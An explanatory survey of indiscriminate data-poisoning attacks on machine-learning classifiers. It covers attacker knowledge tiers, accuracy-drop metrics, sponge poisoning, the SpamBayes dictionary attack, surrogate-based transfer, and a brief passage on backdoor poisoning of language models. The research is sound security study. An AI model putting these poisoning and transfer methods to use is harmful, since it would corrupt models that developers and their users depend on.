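# Indiscriminate data poisoning: what the attacker knows, how many samples are corrupted, and label-flip and other variants

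## What indiscriminate poisoning is and how its damage is measured

Indiscriminate data poisoning is an attack that corrupts part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes more mistakes in general, on ordinary inputs that the attacker never touches. The idea comes from computer security. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. The attacker sends junk mail padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail. When the filter retrains on these messages as spam, it learns to associate everyday words with spam and starts to block real mail.

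### Where the poison enters

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as an email or a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. To build one, a developer gathers a training set, in which each input comes with a label that gives its class. A loss function scores the model's answer on each example: the loss is low when the answer fits the label and high when it does not. Training searches for the parameters w with the lowest average loss over the n examples,

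minimise over w: (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ),

usually with an added penalty that keeps the model simple. What the developer really cares about is errors on new inputs. To estimate those, the developer holds back a test set that plays no part in training and counts the share of it that the model classifies correctly.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, point out that this arrangement depends on stationarity, the assumption that the training data and later data come from the same distribution, so that a low loss on one suggests a low loss on the other. An attacker who can write to the training set breaks this assumption. Each poisoned sample counts as much as a clean one in the average loss, so the optimiser will give up some accuracy on clean samples whenever doing so reduces the loss on poisoned ones enough to lower the average.

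Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, model the attack as a game. Let μ be the distribution of honest data and S a clean training set drawn from it. The attacker adds a set P of at most ε|S| poisoned samples, where ε is the poisoning ratio. The victim trains on S and P together and obtains a model h. The attacker tries to maximize the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a fresh pair (x, y) drawn from μ. Other versions let the attacker alter or relabel existing samples, with the same aim. In every version, only errors on clean data count, so misclassifying the poisoned samples does not add to the damage.

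### Targeted attacks and backdoors

Poisoning can also have narrower aims. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, illustrate the difference with a diagram in which photographs of dogs and parrots lie on opposite sides of a boundary the classifier has learned.

In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker relabels some dogs as parrots and some parrots as dogs. Training on these labels shifts the whole boundary between the two classes, so the model misclassifies future photographs of both animals. A targeted attack leaves the boundary almost unchanged except for a small bulge around one particular dog, which the model now classifies as a parrot while classifying nearly everything else as before. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a yellow sticker to a few training photographs and labels them all "parrot". The model still recognizes ordinary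 dogs, but it classifies any dog with a yellow sticker as a parrot. The attacker must also add this sticker, called the trigger, to the input at test time, which an indiscriminate attacker never needs to do.

Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks need different measures of damage. Overall test accuracy reflects the damage from indiscriminate poisoning but not from targeted attacks, which cause no significant loss of performance, as *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) notes. For backdoors, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses ordinary test metrics for label flipping and adds a success rate for backdoors.

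### Availability, integrity and the kind of error

Security engineers sort attacks by what they violate. An availability violation stops legitimate users from using the system normally. An integrity violation makes the system do something the attacker wants while otherwise seeming to work. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, follows the usual classification, which puts indiscriminate poisoning under availability and the other two kinds under integrity. Indiscriminate poisoning is therefore often called "availability poisoning".

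Older papers used "integrity" and "availability" differently. Barreno and colleagues had filters in mind, where one class is hostile and the other benign. For them, an integrity attack produced false negatives (spam gets through) and an availability attack usually produced false positives (real mail gets blocked). Whether an attack was targeted or indiscriminate was a separate question. An indiscriminate integrity attack was therefore possible, as when a spammer mistrains a filter to pass any of many variants of one message. The later mapping combines the type of error with whether the attack is targeted. This is convenient for tasks such as distinguishing dogs from parrots, where neither class is hostile, but it means the same word can refer to different errors in papers from 2010 and 2022. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) uses the terms in yet another way, reserving "availability attack"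 for attacks that perturb the entire training set and listing indiscriminate poisoning as a separate type.

With more than two classes, an attacker may also care which wrong class the model predicts. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) introduced the terms error-generic and error-specific. An error-generic attacker accepts any wrong class and maximises the model's loss L(V, w) on a clean validation set V. An error-specific attacker creates a second set V′, with the same inputs but the labels the attacker wants the model to give, and minimises L(V′, w). Indiscriminate attacks are mostly error-generic; *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes that case as denial of service through as many misclassifications as possible, in any class. But an indiscriminate attack can also be error-specific, for example if the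 attacker wants every handwritten digit read as the next one up. With two classes the distinction disappears, because each input has only one wrong class.

### Accuracy drop and the added-error test

The basic measure of damage is the accuracy drop, which is how many percentage points of accuracy a model loses on clean test data when it is trained on poisoned data instead of clean data. Computing it requires training a model on each dataset, which an experimenter can do but a victim usually cannot.

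Recent figures come from Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*. Logistic regression is a simple classifier with a flat boundary. The attacker in these experiments injects samples whose labels alternate between the two classes and chooses their features, within the normal range, so as to maximise the loss on the clean training data. The table gives mean results over five random splits of each dataset. Its last two columns use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and is computed from the true and false positives and negatives:

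MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, however common that answer is.

| Dataset | Accuracy drop, ε = 5% | Accuracy drop, ε = 20% | MCC drop, ε = 5% | MCC drop, ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 9.9 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Smarket (stock index direction) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.004 | −0.025 |
| fgl (forensic glass) | 1.5 | 17.1 | 0.049 | 0.692 |
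| College | 14.4 | 18.5 | 0.441 | 0.774 |
| OJ (brand choice) | 3.5 | 9.3 | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Banknote (counterfeits) | 13.2 | 28.7 | 0.270 | 0.596 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 2.7 | 9.9 | 0.067 | 0.276 |
| Spambase (spam) | 26.0 | 26.7 | 0.667 | 0.769 |

At the same poisoning ratio of 5%, accuracy falls by about one percentage point on one dataset and by 26 points on another. These results come from a local search, which is not guaranteed to find the worst attack, so the worst-case drop may be larger.

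Accuracy drop can mislead in several ways, most of which appear in this table. A small drop may mean that the clean model had little accuracy to lose. The clean Smarket model is right 51.2% of the time, close to a coin toss, so its drop of 0.3 points at ε = 20% (standard deviation 2.8) doesn't show that the dataset is robust. A moderate drop can also hide a model that has stopped working. In College, 73% of the examples belong to one class, so a model that always predicts that class keeps about 73% accuracy. Costa and colleagues found that the poisoned College model's MCC was close to zero from ε = 15% upwards, while accuracy had fallen by less than 19 points. Accuracy also measures only which side of the boundary an input falls on. On Spambase it barely moved between ε = 5% and ε = 20%, while the loss on clean training data, which the attacker was maximising, rose from about 908 to 998.

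The drop also doesn't account for how many poisoned samples the attacker used. As in earlier work, Suya and colleagues therefore apply a stricter standard, counting an attack as effective only if the error it adds exceeds the poisoning ratio. An attacker who adds 3 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones must raise test error by more than 3 percentage points.

In the table, College, Banknote and Spambase pass the test at ε = 5%, and the other five datasets fail. At ε = 20%, only Banknote and Spambase pass. College fails at the higher ratio, even though its model is more damaged there, because the damage had almost levelled off while the threshold kept rising. The test therefore measures the attack's efficiency, and a failed test does not mean that the victim has a usable model.

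Comparing the added error with ε also ignores the initial error. Suppose poisoning at ε = 3% raises a malware detector's error from 0.3% to 2.7%. The attack counts as a failure because the added error, 2.4 points, is below 3%, even though the detector now makes nine times as many mistakes. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of added error to initial error might matter more in security-critical uses, and leave it for future work. For attacks that relabel existing samples instead of adding new ones, the comparison also depends on how one counts the samples.

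### Honest mistakes

Training sets contain accidental labelling errors. Muñoz-González and colleagues mention malware collections gathered through services such as VirusTotal, where labelling errors are a frequent complaint. A wrong label has the same effect on training whether it was added by mistake or by an attacker, so the drop in accuracy can't be used to distinguish the two.

Poisoning is still different from accidental error. NIST defines an availability attack as "deliberate interference" with a system, which excludes honest error. The distinction matters in practice because an attacker picks the samples that do the most harm, whereas accidents affect samples regardless of the harm that results. A developer who has shown that a model tolerates 5% random label noise has therefore learned little about how it would perform if an attacker chose which 5% of labels to corrupt.

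### Sponge poisoning

Some attacks make a model unavailable without making it wrong. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, attacked the efficiency of neural networks on specialised chips. Many of the numbers that pass between a network's layers are zero, and these chips save time and energy by skipping the multiplications that involve them. Sponge poisoning fills in the zeros. On a chosen fraction of the training updates the attacker replaces the loss with

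loss − c · Σ φ² / (φ² + σ),

where φ runs over the network's activations, σ is a small constant and c sets the strength of the attack. Each term of the sum is 0 for a silent neuron and close to 1 for an active one, so the sum roughly counts active neurons, and training now pushes that count up while it keeps predictions accurate.

An attack on 5% of training updates made VGG16, an image network trained on photographs of celebrities, use 1.56 times as much energy as the same network trained without the attack. Its test accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.6%. The energy the chip saved by skipping zeros fell from 37% to about 2%. On a different network trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack raised energy use by 22% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. All the energy figures come from a hardware simulator.

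Sponge poisoning falls outside the definition of indiscriminate poisoning used here because it does not aim to cause errors, although it affects every input and NIST counts energy and latency attacks as availability attacks. It also requires the attacker to have more access. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes an attacker who controls a fraction of the training data, but the original algorithm changes the training objective, which requires some control over the training process. Later evidence conflicts on how much the fraction matters. Cinà and colleagues found its influence negligible next to that of c, whereas in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) energy use and delay rose with the share of sponge samples, and pruning the network reduced both.

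A related attack on language models works through data alone. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes a case in which poisoning less than 1% of the training data made a model produce endless output whenever a trigger appeared, with 100% success. The attack works as a backdoor, but it harms availability. Measuring the drop in accuracy would not reveal the backdoor or the loss of availability.

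### The collapse of one rare class

The hardest case for the definition is an attack that ruins accuracy on a single class. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 clips from road junctions in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4% of the clips and trucks 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as cars, 0.5% of the dataset, and left the audio unchanged. The poisoned model classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, up from roughly none before the attack. Overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after.

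Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by each class's share of the test data. If a class has share β and its accuracy falls from a to a′ while accuracy on the other classes stays the same, overall accuracy falls by β(a − a′), which is at most β. Complete failure on trucks can therefore lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points. Dahme states that the bound holds for any architecture and any attack method, but it holds only if the other classes are unharmed. An attack that also reduces accuracy on buses and trams can lower overall accuracy by more.

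The result is less startling than "0.5%" suggests. The 48 flips were about 26% of the roughly 182 truck clips in the training set. The test used fewer than 80 trucks and three training runs. A model that always answers "car" would score 84.4% on this data, only about three points below the clean model. It is also odd that accuracy did not change, because if the clean model had recognised its trucks, misclassifying them after poisoning should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either the clean model already confused many trucks with something other than cars, or gains elsewhere made up the difference. Dahme does not report the clean model's accuracy on trucks, which would settle the question.

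Dahme calls the attack targeted. On the terms above, it is error-specific and falls between targeted and indiscriminate. It affects ordinary, unmodified inputs that the attacker does not choose individually, but they all come from one class. Barreno and colleagues allowed for such cases by calling each of their axes a spectrum. The attack fails the added-error test because corrupting 0.5% of the samples adds no error.

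Measuring accuracy separately for each class would have exposed the collapse. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) observed that earlier poisoning research had mostly targeted overall accuracy and disregarded the errors within each class.

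## What the attacker is assumed to know

How well an attacker can choose poisoned samples depends on what they know about the victim. An attacker who has the victim's training set and can repeat its training can test poisoned samples on their own copy of the model, measure the damage and improve the samples. One who knows only that a company filters English email has to guess what will work. Papers on poisoning differ widely in how much knowledge they assume, and they don't always use the same name for the same assumption.

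### Six things an attacker might know

Muñoz-González and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge with four items: the training data D, the features X, the learning algorithm M (with the objective it minimises) and the trained weights w. Features are the quantities the model receives as input. For images these are usually the pixels, but a malware detector first turns each file into a list of measurements. An attacker who doesn't know which measurements it takes will struggle to design a harmful file. Cinà and colleagues add the test data as a fifth item. The sixth is the defence, for example a filter that removes suspicious samples before training.

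The attacker cannot know the final weights in advance, because the victim trains the model after the poison arrives. An attacker who has the training data and knows the algorithm can estimate the weights by training the model themselves. Without that data, the attacker has to estimate them from other data.

Knowing the test data matters less in an indiscriminate attack than in a targeted one. Cinà and colleagues warn that attacks designed for specific test inputs should not be expected to work on others, but an indiscriminate attacker needs errors on inputs in general, so a sample of similar data can stand in for the test data. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) hold back 30% of the training data as this sample and tune their poison to raise the loss on it.

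### Three tiers and their other names

Lu and colleagues sort indiscriminate attacks into three tiers by what the attacker knows. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the training data, test data, model and training procedure. A training-only attacker knows all of this except the test data. A training-data-only attacker knows just the training data.

The back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues, which optimises poisoned samples by tracing the victim's training steps backwards, is a training-only attack. Label flipping is the standard training-data-only attack. Lu and colleagues define perfect knowledge without giving an example. The nearest case is probably the "optimal" attack that *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) used as a benchmark. Its emails contain every possible word, including every word in the test mail, so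 an attacker who had the test mail could do no better against that filter.

The most common alternative terms are white-box and black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system. Cinà and colleagues divide black-box attacks into two kinds. In a transfer attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, builds a surrogate and designs the poison against it. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the victim's model and uses its outputs to refine the attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues use the terms perfect knowledge (PK) and limited knowledge (LK), and their notation marks anything the attacker has to approximate with a hat. In LK-SL ("surrogate learner"), the attacker has the real data but not the algorithm. In LK-SD ("surrogate data"), the attacker has the algorithm but not the real data.

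NIST sorts attackers into three categories by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the strength of the penalty that keeps a model simple). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query the model. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might, for example, know the features and have data from the same distribution as the training set.

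The table lines these schemes up as closely as their definitions allow.

| What the attacker has | Lu and colleagues | Muñoz-González and colleagues | Cinà and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, test data, model, procedure | Perfect knowledge | PK: (D, X, M, w) | White-box | White-box |
| Training data, model, procedure | Training-only | PK: (D, X, M, w) | White-box except for the test data | White-box |
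| Training data only | Training-data-only | LK-SL: (D, X, M̂, ŵ) | Black-box transfer | Gray-box |
| Algorithm and similar data | No tier | LK-SD: (D̂, X, M, ŵ) | Black-box transfer | Gray-box |
| Similar data and features only | No tier | No name | Black-box transfer | Gray-box |
| Answers to queries only | No tier | No name | Black-box query | Black-box |

"Perfect knowledge" has two meanings. Muñoz-González and colleagues use the term for their own attack, but Lu and colleagues place that attack one tier lower because it doesn't use the test data. In all three of their tiers, the attacker has the real training set, so their scheme doesn't cover an attacker who has only similar data.

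Assumptions about the defence cause more confusion. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) calls its attacker's knowledge limited because the attacker doesn't know which defence the victim uses, even though the attacker knows the training data, the features, the model and its objective. NIST's white-box category includes "adaptive" attacks, which the attacker designs with the defence in mind. The attacker in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) is even better informed, because it also sees the parameter values at every training iteration, and it can change objective during training.

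Query attacks are also hard to fit in because the attacker can't learn what a poisoned sample does until the victim has trained on it. Services that keep learning from their users can make this possible. Muñoz-González and colleagues mention PDFRate, an online malware detector that shows users its verdict on a PDF file and lets them confirm or reject it. A malicious user could give false feedback and watch how the verdicts change. NIST treats query access as a capability, separate from the attacker's knowledge. An attacker can have both. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing security risks, lists a black-box targeted attack that uses the real training data and feedback during training. Most black-box poisoning attacks rely on surrogates, according to Cinà and colleagues.

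NIST's examples don't always match its definitions. It calls label flipping a black-box strategy, but an attacker who relabels existing samples must at least be able to see them, and needs to know more to choose the most harmful ones. It also describes the 2008 spam-filter attack as white-box, with an attacker who knew the training data and the model. But Nelson and colleagues write that in many cases the attacker may know only what language the victim's email is likely to be in.

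Extra knowledge can make an attack much more damaging. At ε = 3%, Lu and colleagues found that label flipping lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs by 0.16 points, while their own training-only attack lowered it by 5.54 points. This gap isn't a clean measure of the value of knowledge, because label flipping follows a fixed rule and the other attack took 162 hours of optimisation. But the attacker could not have run the stronger attack in that form without the model to optimise against.

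### The spam-filter dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues' attack shows how little an attacker may need. They attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The filter gives each word w a raw spam score,

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w)),

where s(w) is the fraction of the spam emails in the training set that contain w, and h(w) is the same fraction for the legitimate emails. It then smooths these scores and combines the most telling ones into a score for the whole message.

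Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, and a word appears in 50 of the legitimate emails and 5 of the spam emails. Its raw score is about 0.09, which marks it as a sign of legitimate mail. If the attacker sends 101 junk emails that contain the word, and the filter trains on them as spam, the score rises to about 0.68.

The attacker can do this to a whole dictionary at once. Adding one word to an attack email doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the spam score of a message. So an attacker who doesn't know which words the victim's mail contains should include as many as possible. Nelson and colleagues tried two word lists, an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. About 61,000 words were on both lists.

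The test used a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam. With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The plain dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and common misspellings of real email. The Usenet postings were in effect surrogate data, and the attack worked better with them because they were closer to real email.

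The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack emails were very long. At a poisoned share of 2%, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the original training set, counting repeats. Nelson and colleagues point this out and add that an attack with fewer words would probably be harder to detect.

The attacker didn't need the victim's mail or the trained filter, but the design of the attack depends on how SpamBayes scores words and on the victim training on incoming spam. That's easy to find out for a popular program with public code. In the notation above, this is closest to LK-SD, which would be gray-box under NIST's definitions.

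Knowing more mainly let the attacker write shorter emails. In a targeted version of the attack, Nelson and colleagues tried to block one message, so they needed only the words likely to appear in it. Guessing 30% of those words changed how the filter classified 60% of the target messages.

### How poison transfers to an unseen model

The dictionary attack works because, with this filter, including more words always helps the attacker. Most models don't have this property, so an attacker who can't see the victim's model usually builds a substitute.

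1. The attacker collects surrogate data, ideally from the same distribution as the victim's training set.
2. They train a surrogate model on it. This may be a different type of model from the victim's.
3. They design poisoned samples as if the surrogate were the real target, adjusting each sample to raise the surrogate's loss on held-out clean data.
4. They get those samples into the victim's training set, for instance by posting them where the victim collects data. The victim trains on them, and the attacker hopes that the damage carries over.

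No step requires a query to the victim.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out when this should succeed. Let g be the gradient of the victim's validation loss with respect to a poisoned sample, meaning the direction in which changing the sample raises that loss fastest. Let ĝ be the same gradient for the surrogate. An attacker who can move the sample a distance r will move it along ĝ, the only direction they can compute. If r is small, the victim's loss rises by roughly

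r · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between g and ĝ. A white-box attacker would get r · ‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box damage that survives the transfer. The size of g depends on the victim alone, and tends to be smaller for strongly regularised models, which a heavy penalty keeps simple. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the stability of the surrogate's loss. If it changes a lot when the attacker trains on a different sample of data, the poison may exploit a quirk that the victim doesn't share.

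They tested this on images of handwritten 8s and 9s, with 500 clean training samples, 1,000 validation samples for computing the attack and 1,000 test samples. They added up to 125 poisoned samples (ε = 25%, or 20% of the resulting training set) and averaged the results over ten random splits. The surrogates were support vector machines (SVMs) with straight boundaries, SVMs with curved boundaries, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. The victims were the same eight models plus random forests (collections of decision trees) and several neural networks.

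Poison generally transferred best when the surrogate was regularised about as strongly as the victim. The exceptions were strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates, whose poison seemed to transfer better to linear classifiers in general. Poison tended to do more damage when the two gradients were more closely aligned, as the formula predicts. The surrogate's stability mattered less, and for SVMs the less stable surrogates even did better. In attacks on test inputs, by contrast, the simpler and more stable surrogates were usually best. An attacker planning to poison a model therefore benefits from learning how strongly it is regularised, even if they learn nothing else about it.

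Random forests resisted the transferred poison quite well, and so did neural networks when the poison came from strongly regularised linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these models have enough capacity to fit odd samples without changing how they classify the rest. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise write that deep networks can memorise poisoned samples with little loss of performance on benign ones.

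Sometimes the transferred attack did more damage than the white-box attack on the same victim. This can't happen under the formula, since a cosine can't exceed 1, but the formula is an approximation for small changes. Over larger ones, the white-box search can get stuck at a poor solution, and a smoother surrogate may help the attacker avoid it.

The results were weaker on a second dataset, of faces, which had 300 training images per split. Demontis and colleagues found no significant difference there between strongly and weakly regularised surrogates (p-values from 0.11 to 0.75), and they suspect that the training sets were too small. They specify separate training data for the surrogate in their experiments on test inputs but not in their poisoning experiments, so the poisoning results are better evidence about an attacker who doesn't know the model than about one who doesn't have the training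 data.

The same limit applies to an earlier test by Muñoz-González and colleagues, in which the attacker had the victim's real training set of 100 samples and lacked only the algorithm. On spam and ransomware data, poison designed on one linear classifier worked about as well on another. It did less but still noticeable harm to a small neural network. Poison designed on the neural network had much less effect on the linear models.

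Two more recent tests used backdoors. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) varied the surrogate's architecture and optimiser while keeping the victim the same, and reports that the attack still transferred well. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), the attacker chose poisoned training examples using one language model, LLaMA-3-8B, and tested the same examples on nine others. On two of the tasks, the advantage of the chosen sets was comparable across model families. The paper also tested TRAK, which scores training examples one at a time by their estimated influence on a model. Sets that TRAK chose using the victim's own model were never the most effective against that victim, so access to the real model again did not guarantee the best attack.

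These results are only indirect evidence about indiscriminate poisoning. A backdoor attack has to make the model learn one association and can leave its other behavior unchanged. Demontis and colleagues expected poison that lowers overall accuracy to be much harder to transfer, because it has to change predictions on most inputs. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes transferability as generally high, but that seems too confident for indiscriminate attacks on large modern networks.

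### Should a defender assume a fully informed attacker?

Many papers give the attacker full knowledge even though few real attackers have it. The argument for doing so has two premises.

A defender can't count on secrecy. Many victims train on public data, and many machine-learning libraries are open source. NIST describes attacks that recover training examples from a deployed model, or extract information about the model itself, by querying it. Even if the data and model stay secret, an attacker may be able to use a surrogate for them.

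The second is that knowledge never takes options away. A fully informed attacker can ignore what they know and run any attack that a less informed one could. If A is the set of attacks open to the less informed attacker and B the set open to the fully informed one, then A is contained in B, and

max over A of the damage ≤ max over B of the damage,

provided that both can add the same number of samples and draw them from the same feasible set. A defence that limits the damage from every attack in B therefore limits the damage from every attack in A.

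Both premises look sound to me as stated, but the conclusion holds only for the true maximum damage, which experiments rarely find. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that perfect-knowledge attacks reveal upper bounds on the damage. Such an experiment measures the damage done by one search procedure, and Demontis and colleagues found transferred attacks that did more. A defence that withstands a particular white-box attack could still fail against a less informed attacker with a better search. To rely fully on the argument, a defender needs a certificate that covers every attack within the stated limits.

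The usual objection is that this overstates the real risk. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* argues that black-box attacks are probably closer to real life, and NIST calls them the most practical kind. Real attackers often don't use optimisation at all. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. These were attacks on test inputs, but there is little reason to expect poisoners to use more elaborate methods than they need.

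One objection to testing only against weak attackers is that a defence can look good in those tests and then fail against stronger attackers. NIST describes a history of this among defences against test-time attacks, and a single study got past 13 of them. A poorly informed attacker can also do considerable harm, as the dictionary attack showed. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, the attacker got past existing defences without knowing the defence, and in some cases the defended model performed worse than an unprotected one.

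The objection does hold against reading worst-case results as forecasts. A 5.54-point drop in accuracy, caused by an attacker who has the whole training set and can repeat the victim's training, is not an estimate of what a stranger posting images online would achieve. Defences can also reduce accuracy on clean data, so a developer who defends against an attacker who never appears may give up accuracy for protection they don't need.

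For a paper that proposes an attack, the cautious assumption is instead that the attacker knows less, because more knowledge makes the attack easier to carry out and the result less alarming. Lu and colleagues chose the middle tier because test data are often proprietary and existing attacks that used only the training data had little effect on deep networks.

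## What the attacker can change, and how the changes are counted

An attacker's knowledge determines how well they can choose poisoned samples, but their access to the training set limits which changes they can make. Someone who posts images online can add samples but can't change the ones the victim already has. A paid annotator can change labels but not images. Papers also count these changes differently, so two attacks that both corrupt "20%" of the data may not be the same size.

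### Four powers

An attacker may be able to add samples to a training set, alter the inputs or labels of existing samples, or remove samples.

Adding samples requires the least access. Lu and colleagues focus on it because an attacker can leave poisoned data where the victim will collect it, whereas changing existing data usually means breaking into the victim's database. Removing samples gets much less attention in this literature, although it doesn't always require a break-in. For example, a site owner who takes pages down or blocks a crawler removes samples from the next training set.

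The attacker's powers overlap, since altering or relabelling a sample has the same effect as removing the original and adding a poisoned version. An attacker who can only add samples leaves every clean sample in place, so the model can still learn from all of them.

The table shows which powers allow dirty-label attacks, in which poisoned samples carry wrong labels, and which allow clean-label attacks, in which their labels look correct to a human.

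| Power | Dirty-label version | Clean-label version |
|---|---|---|
| Adding samples | New images with wrong labels | Junk emails full of everyday words, correctly labelled as spam |
| Altering inputs | Changed images that also get wrong labels | Slightly changed images that keep their correct labels |
| Changing labels | Label flipping | None, because the new label is wrong |
| Removing samples | None | None, because the attacker leaves only honest samples |

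Clean-label attacks matter because attackers often don't control the labels. Cinà and colleagues point out that human experts or automated procedures may assign or check them. An attacker who posts altered photographs of cats can expect the victim's annotators to label them "cat". The distinction between clean-label and other attacks is clearer for photographs than for rows of medical measurements, where nobody can tell at a glance which label is right.

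### Why one attack can have several names

"Label-flip", "dirty-label" and "bilevel" describe different aspects of an attack, so more than one can apply to the same attack. "Label-flip" means that the attacker changed only the labels. "Dirty-label" means that the poisoned samples have wrong labels. "Bilevel" describes how the attacker chose the samples, by optimising them while accounting for how the victim will train.

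Every label-flip attack is therefore also a dirty-label attack. It is also bilevel if the attacker chooses which labels to flip by working out how the victim's model will respond. The back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues flips a sample's label and then optimises its input, so it is dirty-label and bilevel but not label-flip. Lu and colleagues' own attack is clean-label and bilevel. It feeds images and their labels into a neural network that redraws the images, and it leaves the labels unchanged.

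### The feasible set

The feasible set is the range of inputs and labels that a poisoned sample may take. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, call its members "permissible poisons" and give the example of images within a small distance of clean ones.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The widest possible feasible set contains every such image, including pure static. Most clean-label research uses a much smaller one. If x is the original image and x′ the poisoned one, then for every colour value i,

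|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8 and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 255.

If an attacker can change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11. Papers usually write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. Other papers limit how many pixels can change but let those pixels take any value, or limit the total size of the change across the image.

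Two attacks that poison the same number of samples can differ greatly in the changes they allow. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, found that two existing methods did too little damage on larger photographs at their original limits, so they raised the limit to 16/255 for one and to five pixels for the other. Lu and colleagues set no explicit limit but train their network to reproduce clean images before the attack begins. Their poisoned images look much like the originals when the victim is a neural network but are visibly different when it is logistic regression, so the term "clean-label" fits the attack on logistic regression less well.

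### Converting between ε and λ

The poisoning ratio ε compares added samples with clean ones, and the poisoned share λ compares poisoned samples with the whole final training set. For added samples,

λ = ε / (1 + ε) and ε = λ / (1 − λ).

The table starts from 10,000 clean samples. If the attacker adds poisoned samples equal to 3% of the clean set, they make up 2.9% of the combined set, a negligible difference. Adding 100% gives a poisoned share of only 50%.

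| What the attacker does | Final size | Clean samples left | Poisoned share λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 300 | 10,300 | 10,000 | 2.9% |
| Relabels or alters 300 | 10,000 | 9,700 | 3% |
| Removes 300 | 9,700 | 9,700 | 0% |
| Adds 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Relabels or alters 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 100% |

Relabelled and altered samples are counted as a fraction of the existing training set because they don't change its size. Each one also replaces a clean sample. Removed samples have to be counted separately because removal leaves no poisoned samples in the set.

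A "label flip" attack can relabel existing samples or add mislabelled copies of them, so the term alone doesn't show how the corrupted samples are counted. Lu and colleagues add mislabelled copies and keep the correctly labelled originals. At ε = 100%, where there are as many copies as originals, two neural networks trained on handwritten digits lost at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Someone who assumed that the attacker had relabelled the whole set would wrongly conclude that networks can learn from labels that are all wrong.

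Similar mistakes are easy to make when comparing papers. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "poison ratio" for λ, the share of training images altered. A poison ratio of 50% is equivalent to ε = 100%. To match a ratio of 90%, an attacker who adds samples would have to supply nine for every clean one. A ratio of 100% has no equivalent in ε, because no clean samples remain to divide by. Lu and colleagues use both measures in one paper, with ε for their main results and λ for a comparison with attacks that alter images.

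The choice can also determine whether an attack counts as effective. Suppose an attacker adds 125 samples to 500 clean ones and raises test error by 22 percentage points. The attack fails the added-error test, where the threshold is ε = 25%, but would pass if the threshold were λ = 20%.

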